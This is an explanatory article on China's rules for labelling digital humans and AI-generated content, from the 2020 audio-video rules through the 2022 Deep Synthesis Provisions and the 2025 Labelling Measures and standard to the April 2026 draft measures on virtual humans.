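# China's proposed "digital human" label in the April 2026 draft rules on virtual humans

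## Digital humans in China and how the CAC makes rules

A digital human is a computer-made figure that looks like a person and can speak, move, answer questions or show a personality. Chinese companies use them to sell goods in livestreams, answer customers, read the news and keep people company. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules, the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (the April draft). It invited comments until 6 May.

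Article 13 of the April draft would require a prominent label containing the words "digital human" (数字人) to stay on screen for as long as the figure appears. The duty would fall on the company that provides the figure, whoever publishes with it and the platform that carries the result. Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) also lists bans on "virtual intimate relationships" for under-18s, on building a figure from someone's personal information without consent, and on using a figure to get past identity checks.

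### What a digital human is

*虚拟数字人系列之一*, by He 何, Song 宋 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, defines a digital human mainly by its likeness to a person in appearance, behaviour and interaction. Unlike a robot, a digital human needs a display to exist on. Some have an identity that an audience follows. "Meet GU" is a double of the skier Eileen Gu, while the virtual singers Hatsune Miku and Luo Tianyi correspond to no real person. Others do a job, such as presenting a programme, and their makers intend them to replace staff.

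The April draft covers two ways of animating a figure. For a human-driven figure, motion-capture equipment records a performer's movements and expressions, and software transfers them to the figure in real time, often together with the performer's voice. A computation-driven figure has no performer. Software either generates its speech and movements with a model or plays responses prepared in advance. In a sales host of this type, a language model or a script usually supplies the words, a speech engine voices them, and an animation system moves the mouth and body to match.

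In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide to the April draft for retailers, the lawyer Huang 黄 advises buyers to test a digital human's lip-sync accuracy and response speed, and whether it stops talking when a customer interrupts. Huang thinks badly matched lips and speech can distort a shopper's judgement of what the digital human claims about a product.

Human-driven figures matter for the label because they need not involve any AI. A performer in a motion-capture suit and ordinary computer graphics are enough to make one, and it would still count as a digital human. A viewer who takes "digital human" to mean "AI" would therefore sometimes be wrong. Huang rates one human-driven type, the interactive 3D figure with a real person's face, as the riskiest of all.

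### Where companies use them, and how large the business is

In retail, Huang finds three main uses: livestream hosts, marketing material such as short videos and posters, and customer service on websites and in apps. In the newspaper commentary *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, Nankai University law professor Chen 陈 (2026) points to round-the-clock service, low training costs and ease of copying as commercial advantages. Chen also describes digital humans that handle banking enquiries, present news, guide people through government services and offer emotional support to teenagers and old people.

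Public institutions have also adopted digital humans. The National Museum of China and the technology company Tencent built Ai Wenwen, a digital guide that can introduce visitors to the museum's 1.4 million items, according to Tsinghua University's *China sees wide application of digital humans*. On 11 June 2026, a development zone in Beijing gave an AI-powered virtual idol, Yuri, a "Digital Artist Card" for commercial performances. Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026) describes the card as part of the country's first "regulatory sandbox", or officially supervised trial, for digital performers.

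In January 2026, Sihan 思瀚 (2026), in *工信部拟制定标准规范数字人身份标识 将实现“一人一码”*, reported that China had more than 1.14 million companies related to digital humans, 174,000 of them registered between November 2024 and May 2025. It also gave a forecast of more than 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion) for the 2025 market. That averages about 35,000 yuan of business a year per company, less than the cost of one employee in most Chinese cities. The count therefore probably includes many firms for which digital humans are a sideline or only an entry in their registration papers, so the market forecast is a better guide to the industry's size. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) values China's whole AI industry in 2025 at 1.2 trillion yuan. Digital humans would be roughly 3% of that, if the two estimates define their boundaries in the same way.

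### The official reasons for acting

*Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, a China Daily report on the April draft (Li, 2026), lists the harms that the authorities identified: impersonation of public figures, fraud, misleading advertising and violations of personal rights.

Impersonation has become easy, and Xinhua notes that a few photographs or a short voice recording can be enough for a convincing replica. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a survey of technology law, records that in 2025 Beijing's market regulator handled its first case of an advertiser using AI to forge images of well-known people. That case was also one of false advertising, and the official categories overlap in this way throughout.

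Advertising can mislead without using a real person's face. *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese women's news site 中国妇女网, described AI-made doctors who sell medical products, and promotional videos that call a product "personally tested" although the presenters don't exist and can't have tried it. A label would address this deception directly, since the sales pitch depends on viewers believing the doctor is real.

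A label would do little to stop some of the fraud that officials have in mind. Sihan describes criminals who steal or imitate an existing digital human to pose as someone else. Others use synthetic faces and voices to defeat identity checks. Fraudsters have good reason to leave the label off, and face-verification software does not check for one.

Personal rights include the rights to one's name, image and reputation under the Civil Code, and control over personal information. The courts already protect them. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that using AI to recreate a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights. On 7 September 2026, Xinhua reports, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines against making or spreading recognisable digital replicas without consent. Using someone's face without consent is still a violation if the result is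 labelled "digital human", so the April draft relies on its consent rules to address this harm.

According to Li and Sihan's reporting, officials justify the rules by describing types of misuse, without counting victims or losses. Li reports that officials want more digital humans in government and public services, and Chen lists national and local plans that promote the technology. Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's computer emergency response centre, called digital humans "highly deceptive and realistic" in a commentary that praised the April draft for leaving the industry room to grow.

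### The CAC and its kinds of rule

China had no statute devoted to AI in January 2026, as Jia 贾 and Long 龙 (2026) pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a note on another CAC draft. Regulators have instead used general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and have added narrower rules for one use of AI after another. The CAC writes most of these narrower rules, often jointly with other ministries.

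The CAC oversees online content nationwide and coordinates other authorities. The telecommunications regulator controls market access and network resources, and the police deal with crime. The CAC (2026) set out this division of labour in a July draft revision of the general measures on internet information services. Local cyberspace offices do the same coordination in their own regions.

The CAC's texts differ in legal force. Laws rank highest, and only the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee can pass them. The CAC may draft a law, as it did with the Anti-Cyberviolence Law that it released for comment on 29 July 2026. CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* explains that this draft builds on a departmental regulation in force since August 2024, so the regulator can make rules on a subject before the legislature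 takes it up. Administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues, rank below laws.

A departmental rule is the next step down. A ministry or an agency such as the CAC issues it by signed order, on the basis of existing laws. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, the rules on synthetic media in force since 10 January 2023, are one example. The Labelling Measures on marking AI-generated content, titled *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in one English translation, were sent to local authorities under a numbered notice, and Chinese lawyers class such texts as "normative documents". Unlike a departmental rule, a normative document cannot create fines of its own. The April draft contains fines, from 10,000 yuan up to 200,000 yuan in cases that endanger life or health, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative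 Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), so the CAC presumably means to issue it as a departmental rule.

Mandatory national standards are technical documents that can specify, for example, how a label required by a rule must look. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issue them with the prefix GB, while voluntary standards have the prefix GB/T. GB 45438-2025, the *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), accompanies the Labelling Measures. The two bodies issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September, the same day as the Measures. A second mandatory standard may follow for digital humans. Sihan reports that in January 2026 the industry ministry asked for comments on a plan to write one that would give every digital human in commercial or public use in China its own identity code. This was a proposal to begin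 drafting, a stage earlier than a draft standard.

These layers can apply to the same advertisement. Article 2 of the *互联网广告管理办法* (2023), the market regulator's measures on internet advertising, requires advertisers to display any information required by laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules or mandatory national standards. If the CAC adopted the "digital human" label in a departmental rule, advertisers would have to display it under the advertising measures too.

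### From draft to binding rule

A draft for comment has no legal force, so the CAC cannot fine anyone under it. The CAC first publishes a notice with the text, an email and a postal address for comments, and a deadline. Officials then revise the text and sometimes release it for comment again, as the CAC did in July 2026 with the internet information measures, after a first round of comments and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law. For a departmental rule, the agency's leaders next approve the text at an office meeting, and any partner ministries consent to it. The heads of all the bodies involved then sign an order, which also sets when the rule takes effect.

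The Deep Synthesis Provisions went through each of these steps. The CAC released the draft in January 2022, and Creemers (2022) translated it as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*. The order at the head of the final *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) records that a CAC office meeting approved the provisions on 3 November 2022 and that the industry and public security ministries consented. It carries three signatures dated 25 November, ten months after the draft's release, and sets 10 January 2023 as the effective date.

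The CAC can move faster, and took three and a half months to get its rules on AI companions from draft to final text. Its notice (2025) opened the draft for comment on 27 December 2025, with a deadline of 25 January. The final measures came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a survey of that spring's rules by Duan 段, Wang 王 and colleagues (2026).

The April draft has taken longer than that. *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation database, lists the draft as "processing consultation" after comments closed on 6 May. On 5 August Chen was still urging the authorities to bring the measures into force soon. If the draft moves at the pace of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a signed order would come around February 2027.

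### Four roles in one livestream

The CAC divides the people and companies behind a digital human into four roles. Suppose a cosmetics brand wants to sell face cream on the video platform Douyin overnight, when hiring a human host would be expensive.

The brand rents a virtual host from the service provider, a company whose tools let customers design a figure and publish with it. The provider buys its speech synthesis and animation engine from a supplier, the technical supporter. The brand is the service user because it writes the sales script and runs the stream from its own account. Douyin, which carries the stream to the public, is the distribution platform. The shopper watching at home has none of these four roles, although most people would call her the user. The performer whose face is used for the host has none of them either, but holds rights against the others.

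A party's role depends on what it does, so it can change. A marketing agency that runs the stream for the brand may also become a service user. The brand's role is less clear if it uses the same digital human in its own app to answer customers. Huang expects brands to be service users most of the time, though a retailer can also be a provider. CTILS classes businesses that deploy virtual customer service representatives as providers. The definition of a provider does not settle the question because it describes a provider as someone who provides digital human services.

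The uncertainty matters little for the label, because providers, service users and distribution platforms would all be responsible for it. Only the fourth party, the technical supporter, would have no such duty. Li quotes Yu Xun, a law professor in Shanghai, who singled out the inclusion of service users. Yu said cheap AI tools now let ordinary people make and publish digital humans, so duties can no longer rest with large companies alone. In the cosmetics example, the brand could not deflect a complaint about an unlabelled host by blaming the company that built it.

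## The first labelling duties: synthetic media rules from 2020 to 2023

China's first duty to label synthetic media took effect on 1 January 2020, under rules on online audio and video services that the CAC had issued in November 2019 with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Article 11 required anyone who used deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI), virtual reality or similar new technology to make, publish or spread "non-genuine" (非真实) audio or video to label it prominently.

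The duty applied to services that let people make, publish or share recordings, and to their users. Article 12 also required the services to install technology for detecting non-genuine recordings. A service that found an unlabelled one had to stop carrying it immediately, and could resume only once it was prominently labelled.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to Zao, a face-swapping app. Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch in August 2019, and a public outcry over privacy and misinformation followed. In its published answers to journalists' questions, the CAC gave deepfakes as a reason for the rules, saying that deepfakes could amplify existing risks to national security, social stability and individual rights. China then had 759 million online video users.

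Sheehan finds both the labelling duty and the scope of the rules vague, the latter perhaps intentionally. The rules did not define "non-genuine", which could have covered a film's computer effects as well as a forged speech. Nor did they specify the label's wording, size or position. Like the Labelling Measures, they were issued under a numbered notice and contained no fines of their own, and Article 18 left penalties to existing laws.

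### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

The 2020 rules applied only to sound and video. The Deep Synthesis Provisions that followed also apply to text, still images and virtual scenes, partly because of a change in vocabulary. In May 2020 Tencent's policy think tank argued in a report that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term. According to Sheehan, the new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. The Communist Party's Central Committee still asked for rules on "deepfakes" that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term.

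How the term reached the drafters is unknown. Sheehan suspects that the report partly backfired on Tencent, because it described many harmless uses of the technology and the CAC then wrote a definition broad enough to cover them.

The CAC published the final text on 11 December 2022, according to an English copy titled *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). Companies had 30 days to prepare.

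Article 23 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions defines deep synthesis as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other "generative and synthesising algorithms" to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. It lists six groups of examples, including question-and-answer software, text-to-speech, music generation, face swapping and image repair. The sixth group is 3D reconstruction, digital simulation and similar techniques for creating or editing "digital characters" (数字人物) or virtual scenes. The Provisions do not define "digital characters", which in Chinese is one character longer than the 2026 label's "digital human" (数字人).

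This definition is wide enough to cover retouched photographs and computer-written product descriptions. If all of them carried a warning, people would soon stop noticing warnings. The Provisions deal with this by requiring a technical mark on all deep synthesis content and a prominent label on only some of it.

### Marks for all content, labels for some

Article 16 requires providers of deep synthesis services to use technical means to mark everything their customers generate or edit with the service, without interfering with customers' use of the content. Sheehan describes this mark as a digital watermark. Providers must also keep logs. The mark is required even on harmless content, but viewers need not be able to see it, so it may not warn them.

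The warning comes under Article 17. A provider must place a prominent label in a "reasonable position or area" of the content, telling the public about the synthesis, if its service is on a list and may cause the public to be confused or mistaken (可能导致公众混淆或者误认). The list has five items:

- text services that simulate a person, such as chatbots and automatic writing tools;
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change the features that identify a speaker;
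- face generation, face swapping and the manipulation of faces or postures in images and video, along with edits that significantly change a person's identifying features;
- highly realistic virtual scenes that people can enter or interact with;
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

The last item is so broad that the list excludes very little, so the labelling duty is limited mainly by the "may confuse the public" test. The Provisions give no criteria for this test, such as how likely the confusion must be or whether the public means an average adult or the most trusting viewer. The provider makes the first judgement, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that nobody would be fooled.

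Article 17 imposes a lighter duty on providers of services outside this paragraph. They must offer customers a way to add a prominent label and remind them that they may use it. Software that sharpens old photographs clearly falls under this duty. A tool that generates cartoon faces is harder to classify, because face generation is on the list but a cartoon is unlikely to confuse anyone. The sensible reading is that the lighter duty applies, since otherwise Article 17 would impose a duty on the provider of the photograph software but none on the provider of the cartoon tool.

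Article 18 forbids any organisation or individual to use technical means to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label. The penalties in Article 22 are narrower. They apply to providers and technical supporters that break the Provisions, but to a customer who removes a label only if the removal is also a public-order offence or a crime.

Under the Labelling Measures of 2025, the first paragraph of Article 17 still determines which services need an explicit label. Han Kun's lawyers included the Provisions in their April 2026 survey of current AI rules and thought that virtual idol apps could fall under them.

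### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC rewrote much of the labelling duty between the draft that Creemers translated and the signed order.

| | January 2022 draft | Final Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who must label | Providers, a term that included suppliers of the technology | Providers only; technical supporters became a separate group |
| When a prominent label is necessary | Whenever content comes from a listed service | When a listed service may also confuse the public |
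| Where the label goes | A suggested place for each medium, such as a spoken notice for audio or an obvious position for video | A "reasonable position or area" |
| Purpose of the technical mark | To let the provider recognise and trace the content | None stated |
| Content found without its label | The provider must stop transmitting it until it has one | No such duty |
| Removing marks or labels | No ban | Banned for everyone |
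| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct, where no other law set a penalty | None of its own; other laws and regulations apply |

Most of these changes eased the rules for companies. Companies, outside experts or other ministries may have asked for them during the consultation. The confusion test is probably the most important change, because it made the labelling duty depend on whether content might confuse viewers rather than on the type of service. Under the draft, a provider of generated faces would have had to label even a cartoon.

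The loss of the duty to stop transmission mattered less for audio and video, because Article 12 of the 2020 rules already contained nearly the same duty for them and the Deep Synthesis Provisions did not repeal it. Text and still images had no equivalent duty.

The CAC also changed how the rules refer to digital humans. The draft's definition of deep synthesis did not mention digital characters, and its third label category covered images and video of "virtual persons" (虚拟人物). The final text added "digital characters" to the definition and changed "virtual persons" in the label category to "persons" (人物), which more clearly includes synthetic footage of real people. English readers can miss the change because the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) still has "virtual persons".

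The history is a reason for caution about the April draft, whose fines and labelling duty could also change before adoption.

### The overnight sales host in 2023

Suppose the cosmetics brand's virtual host went on air in February 2023, with a photorealistic generated face, a synthetic voice and a language model to answer shoppers' questions. Article 17 lists all three. Han Kun had done a similar analysis of the 2022 draft, matching digital humans' faces, voices and conversation to the CAC's categories. Because digital humans combine several of these techniques, the firm advised their operators to take particular care with the prominent label.

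Under the confusion test, the host needed a label because a viewer could well mistake it for a real saleswoman. If the brand had used a talking cartoon cat instead, it would have had a good argument that no label was needed, although the voice might still have been a problem if it closely imitated a well-known actor.

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the company that rented out the host had to label it. In a livestream, the company would not be running the broadcast, so it had little choice but to build the label into the picture its software produced. The supplier of the speech engine had no labelling duty. The brand had none under Article 17 either, but Article 18 would have barred it from using software to remove the label, and probably from covering the label with a discount banner.

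Although the newer rules did not cover the brand, the vaguer 2020 rules still made it responsible, because it was using a video service to publish non-genuine video made with deep learning.

No rule prescribed the wording of the label. In 2026 Han Kun suggested "this content is AI-generated" (此内容为AI生成) for face swaps and synthetic voices, which clearly meets the requirement to tell the public about the synthesis. It is less clear that "virtual host" would have met it, because shoppers would learn that the presenter is not an ordinary person on camera, but not whether software is also producing the voice and the answers.

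### How long, how large and on whose screen

The Provisions cover where a label goes but not how long it stays on screen. Duration matters little for a photograph, but a sales livestream can run all night, and a shopper who joined four hours in would miss a ten-second notice shown at the start. Since the label has to alert the public, a regulator could reasonably have insisted that it stay up throughout. A provider could have answered that a notice every half hour was enough, and the text would not have settled the dispute.

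The text also does not specify size, colour or typeface. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu describes the 2025 rules, which fixed such details, as a technical upgrade of principles set out in 2022.

The distribution platform's duties were also unclear. If Douyin offered its own avatar-making tools, it was a deep synthesis provider and had to label what they produced. The final Provisions did not require it to check for a label on a host made with other tools. The 2020 rules required it to detect non-genuine video, but did not specify how well the detection had to work.

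On 9 May 2023, four months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect, Douyin told creators, livestreamers and advertisers to mark AI-generated content with a label supplied by the platform. *China's TikTok Asks Content Creators to Be Honest About Using AI* (Dou, 2023) reported that avatar owners also had to register under their real names. South China Morning Post's *TikTok's Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content* traces the policy to the Provisions. However, Douyin made creators answerable for the consequences of what they posted, whereas Article 17 of the Provisions places the labelling duty on the companies behind the tools. According to Global Times' *Douyin asks publishers to clearly mark AI-generated content* (2023), Douyin wanted clear labels "particularly in confusing scenarios", which is close to the legal test, and called for a unified data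 standard across the industry.

Douyin went beyond labelling by also requiring a human to drive any real-time interaction in a livestream, according to Dao Insights' *Douyin tasks creators with labelling AI-driven content*. The cosmetics brand could not have left its virtual host to answer shoppers alone overnight, even with the stream properly labelled. It would have needed someone awake to operate the figure, which would have removed much of the saving.

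### Avatars with a performer behind them

If the brand had complied by hiring a performer in a motion-capture suit, the Deep Synthesis Provisions might not have applied. Their definition of deep synthesis requires a generative algorithm, and a human-driven figure need not use one.

Han Kun took the other view of the 2022 draft, classing the movements of human-driven figures as "posture manipulation", one of the techniques that require a prominent label. The definition also lists virtual reality and, since the final version, digital simulation of characters, which supports this reading. But the draft explained posture manipulation as manipulating the body movements of people in images or videos, which fits doctored footage better than an animated model. The CAC dropped this explanation from the final text without replacing it.

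The confusion test is also awkward to apply to a virtual host driven by a human performer. A shopper who believes that a live person is talking to her is right, and is mistaken only about what that person looks like. Whether this counts as confusion depends on the label's purpose. A human-driven host hardly needs a label if the aim is to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but it needs one as much as any other virtual host if the aim is to stop people from trusting a face that does not exist.

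Han Kun's reading was safer for a company to follow, but a provider that used only hand-built models and real voices had a reasonable argument for leaving the label off. The 2020 rules were more likely to apply to such a provider, since they covered virtual reality and similar technology without requiring a generative algorithm. The April draft removes the doubt because its definition, as Huang sets it out, expressly includes human-driven figures.

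## The 2025 labelling rules and their technical standard

Two texts that took effect on 1 September 2025 settled many details that the Deep Synthesis Provisions had left open. The Labelling Measures specify who must label what. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the labelling standard GB 45438-2025, sets the wording and measurements of the labels.

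The CAC issued the Measures jointly with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The text is dated 7 March 2025, and the CAC posted its notice online on 14 March, which gave companies five and a half months to adapt. In answers to journalists' questions, the CAC said the Measures should make clear which content AI had made, who had made it and where it came from. It also said that any special labelling rules for particular activities would take precedence.

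### Explicit and implicit labels

An explicit label warns users with something they can plainly see or hear, such as words in the corner of a picture. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where software can read it but users would not normally notice it, and is meant to record where the content came from.

The company that provides the generating tool must add both the explicit and the implicit label, though, as before, the explicit one is required only where Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions applies. That article covers services that may confuse people, so a company can argue that its service won't. The standard makes this slightly harder to argue, because its appendix of typical cases names image, music and video generators, which the 2022 list did not mention separately. But the appendix is not binding, and it too covers only services that may confuse people.

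Article 4 of the Measures sets out where the explicit label goes. Text needs a notice or symbol at the start, at the end or somewhere suitable in between, and audio needs a spoken or rhythmic signal at one of the same points. A prominent notice on the app's screen can replace either. Images need a label in a suitable place, and virtual scenes need one in the opening view.

Video must carry a label both in its opening picture and around the area where it plays. The Chinese text joins the two places with "and" (和). English readers can easily miss the second requirement because the sentence is garbled in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a copy of an unofficial translation.

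If a provider lets users download, copy or export what they have made, the file itself must contain an explicit label. A chatbot can label its answers with a line of text at the bottom of its window, but if someone exports an answer as a document, the document must contain a label too.

Article 5 requires implicit labels. Like the 2022 technical mark, they are compulsory even on content that would not mislead anyone. The label goes in the file's metadata, the descriptive information embedded alongside the picture or sound. It must contain a statement that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a number for the content.

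The Measures also encourage, but do not require, providers to add a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself. The CAC explained that watermarks in media files, and any implicit label within running text, were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

### How platforms sort uploads

Suppose the cosmetics brand makes a thirty-second advertisement with an AI video tool and uploads the file to Douyin. Douyin must check the metadata for an implicit label. The notice it must then place beside the advertisement depends on the evidence.

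| Evidence | Notice to viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata clearly identify the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| The platform finds no implicit label, but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| The platform finds no implicit label and the uploader declares nothing, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

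If Douyin finds none of this evidence, it does not have to show viewers a notice. In the other three cases, it must also add its own name or code and a number for the upload to the file's metadata, so that the next platform to receive the file can read the label.

An advertiser that declares its use of AI therefore gets a weaker notice than one whose file still has its implicit label. The Measures do not explain why. The drafters probably reasoned that a platform can check a file but has to trust the uploader's declaration. Still, it is odd for viewers to read that an advertisement "may" be AI-generated when the company that made it has said that it is.

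The categories also leave a small gap when a video reaches Douyin from another platform that has already given it a value of 2 or 3. Its metadata contain an implicit label, so on a literal reading the "may be" and "suspected" notices do not apply. But the label does not clearly identify the content as AI-generated either. It would be sensible for Douyin to repeat the earlier platform's notice.

The number of videos marked as "suspected" depends on how thoroughly the platform checks for AI content, and the Measures do not require it to check very thoroughly. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's network technology bureau, explained why in an article of 2 February 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu wrote that detection is not mandatory because platforms differ in their ability to recognise AI content, and that combining users'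 declarations with platforms' own checks costs less. The 2020 rules on audio and video were stricter about detection.

Large platforms can choose from commercial detection tools. Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation Enhanced Edition 2.0* describes a service that checks an image's metadata for an implicit label and analyses the picture for signs of synthesis. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) listed detection tools, watermarks and disclaimers among the measures that companies such as Douyin, Xiaohongshu and DeepSeek had introduced by early September.

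### Uploaders, app stores and unlabelled files

Under Article 10, anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform has to supply the tool and remind people to use it. The cosmetics brand must make the declaration even if its file's metadata is intact. Douyin had already asked creators to do much the same in its policy.

Article 7 gives app stores a separate duty. Before listing an app, a store must ask the developer whether it offers AI generation and, if it does, check the developer's labelling material. Han Kun's survey instead assigns this duty to the platforms that spread content. The check can keep a tool without labels from reaching the public, but it doesn't cover tools that people use through a website.

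Article 9 lets a provider hand over a file without an explicit label if the customer asks. An advertising agency, for example, may need to edit a clip before adding the label, or may only want to show it to a client. The provider must first make the customer's labelling duties and responsibility clear in the user agreement. It must then keep logs, including information about who received the file, for at least six months.

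This exception covers only the explicit label, and the implicit label stays in the file. According to the CAC's answers, the customer must still declare the content and add an explicit label before publishing it. Six months is a fairly short time to keep the log, which may be gone by the time a clip first causes trouble.

Article 10 also forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing a label, or supplying tools for doing so. Nobody may harm other people's lawful interests through improper labelling. A seller might cause such harm by marking a customer's genuine photograph of a faulty product as AI-generated.

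The bans on forgery and on supplying tools are new. The new wording also requires malice, which the 2022 ban did not, so a person who accidentally cuts off the label while cropping a picture to fit a page has probably done nothing wrong. The Measures do not define "malicious", and they refer to other laws and rules for penalties.

### Wording, size and duration

The labelling standard sets measurable requirements for these duties. Article 11 of the Measures requires providers to follow mandatory national standards, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* argues that such a standard can matter more to compliance staff than the law itself. The standard's English translation uses "should" throughout, which makes it sound optional, but the Chinese word is 应, which marks a requirement in national standards.

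Any label in words must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, together with "generated" (生成), "synthesised" (合成) or both, as in "AI生成" (AI-generated). "AI" alone is acceptable only as a small corner mark on text, which Yu compared to the "TM" sign on trademarks.

| Content | Form of the label | Position | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point between | No minimum |
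| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point between | Normal speaking speed for words |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; optional repeats later | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side; at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view; optional repeats later | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
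| Interactive screen | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | No minimum size; shown continuously |

In a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels tall. On a screen seven centimetres wide, that is 3.5 millimetres, about the height of a capital letter in a large-print book. Labels on text and interactive screens must have a legible typeface and colour. For images, videos and virtual scenes, the standard's legibility requirement covers only the typeface, so pale letters on a pale background are not clearly a breach.

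The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu wrote that it suits clips too short for a spoken notice. The six characters of 人工智能生成 ("generated by artificial intelligence") take two to three seconds to say at the standard's normal speed of 120 to 160 characters a minute.

Voice assistants and automated telephone services must give the signal at the start or end of a "round" of interaction, or at a suitable point in the middle. The standard does not define a round. If a round is one question and one answer, callers could hear the signal many times in a single conversation.

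In an earlier draft from August 2023, the national cybersecurity standards committee proposed that a notice stay on screen continuously wherever AI-generated content appeared. Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) gives the notice's minimum size as 20 pixels in height or 0.3% of the screen's area. For the phone video above, the 2025 standard requires letters more than twice the 20-pixel minimum but lets them disappear after two seconds.

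### What the metadata contain

The implicit label is a line of text in a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The line has seven entries. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, the manual for a tool that writes labels into video files, includes an encoded sample that decodes to these values:

| Entry | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | The content is AI-generated |
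| ContentProducer | 001191330106MA2CFLDG4R10001 | The company whose service made the content |
| ProduceID | LGg1FYm0Tj-s4Ek_qE1bIA | That company's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | LBkc9peJ0Gox… (shortened) | Optional security data from the producer |
| ContentPropagator | 001191330106MA2CFLDG4R10001 | The platform that carries the content |
| PropagateID | LGg1FYm0Tj-s4Ek_qE1bIA | That platform's unique number for the content |
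| ReservedCode2 | LBkc9peJ0Gox… (shortened) | Optional security data from the platform |

The producer's code begins with "00", the version of the coding rules. The next two digits mean that an organisation's registration number follows, which here is 91330106MA2CFLDG4R. The "1" after that stands for a generation service, as opposed to a distribution platform, and "0001" is the number of the service or model.

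A provider may write its name instead of a code. But the standard calls for values made up mainly of unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, so a code is easier for a company with a Chinese name.

None of the seven entries identifies the person who made the video. An investigator would have to ask the provider whose account the ProduceID belonged to. This protects the user's privacy from casual viewers of the file, but not from the authorities.

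In the sample, the producer and the platform are the same because nobody has uploaded the video yet. If the cosmetics brand posted it on Douyin, Douyin would put its own code and number in the platform's entries. If someone then moved the file to Xiaohongshu, Xiaohongshu would replace Douyin's entries with its own. The standard allows only one implicit label per file, and Yu confirmed that the label keeps only the last platform, to reduce transmission, storage and processing. Investigators can use the label to identify the producer and the latest platform, but must trace any platforms in between by other means.

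The standards committee followed up with guides on where to put the field in each type of file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* lists six video formats, including MP4 and MOV. The committee adopted the video guide on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, though companies had seen a draft in June.

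### Live streams and digital humans

The standard mentions neither live streams nor digital humans. A company with a virtual host therefore has to work out which existing category fits best, and its choice greatly affects how long the label stays on screen.

If the stream counts as video, the standard requires a label for only two seconds in the opening picture, which most of an overnight audience would miss. They would also miss the label if the stream counts as a virtual scene, because that category requires one only in the opening view.

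The category for interactive screens would keep the label up throughout. It suits a digital human that answers customers in a brand's own app, where the provider controls the window and can leave "AI生成" at the bottom. A sales host that replies to shoppers' comments is interactive too, but the standard's examples show notices beside text and audio or on the surrounding interface, so a company could reasonably argue that the category was written for chatbots.

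The label that the Measures require around the playing area could also provide a lasting notice, but on Douyin the platform controls that area, not the company that rents out the host. Douyin's own duties begin with checking file metadata. A live stream has no finished file to check at the start, so in practice Douyin would have to rely on the brand's declaration or on its own detection.

Human-driven figures are even harder to bring under either text. Both define their subject as content generated or synthesised "using AI technology" (利用人工智能技术), and a human-driven figure may involve none. Neither text includes the references to virtual reality and digital simulation that gave regulators a possible basis for covering such figures under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

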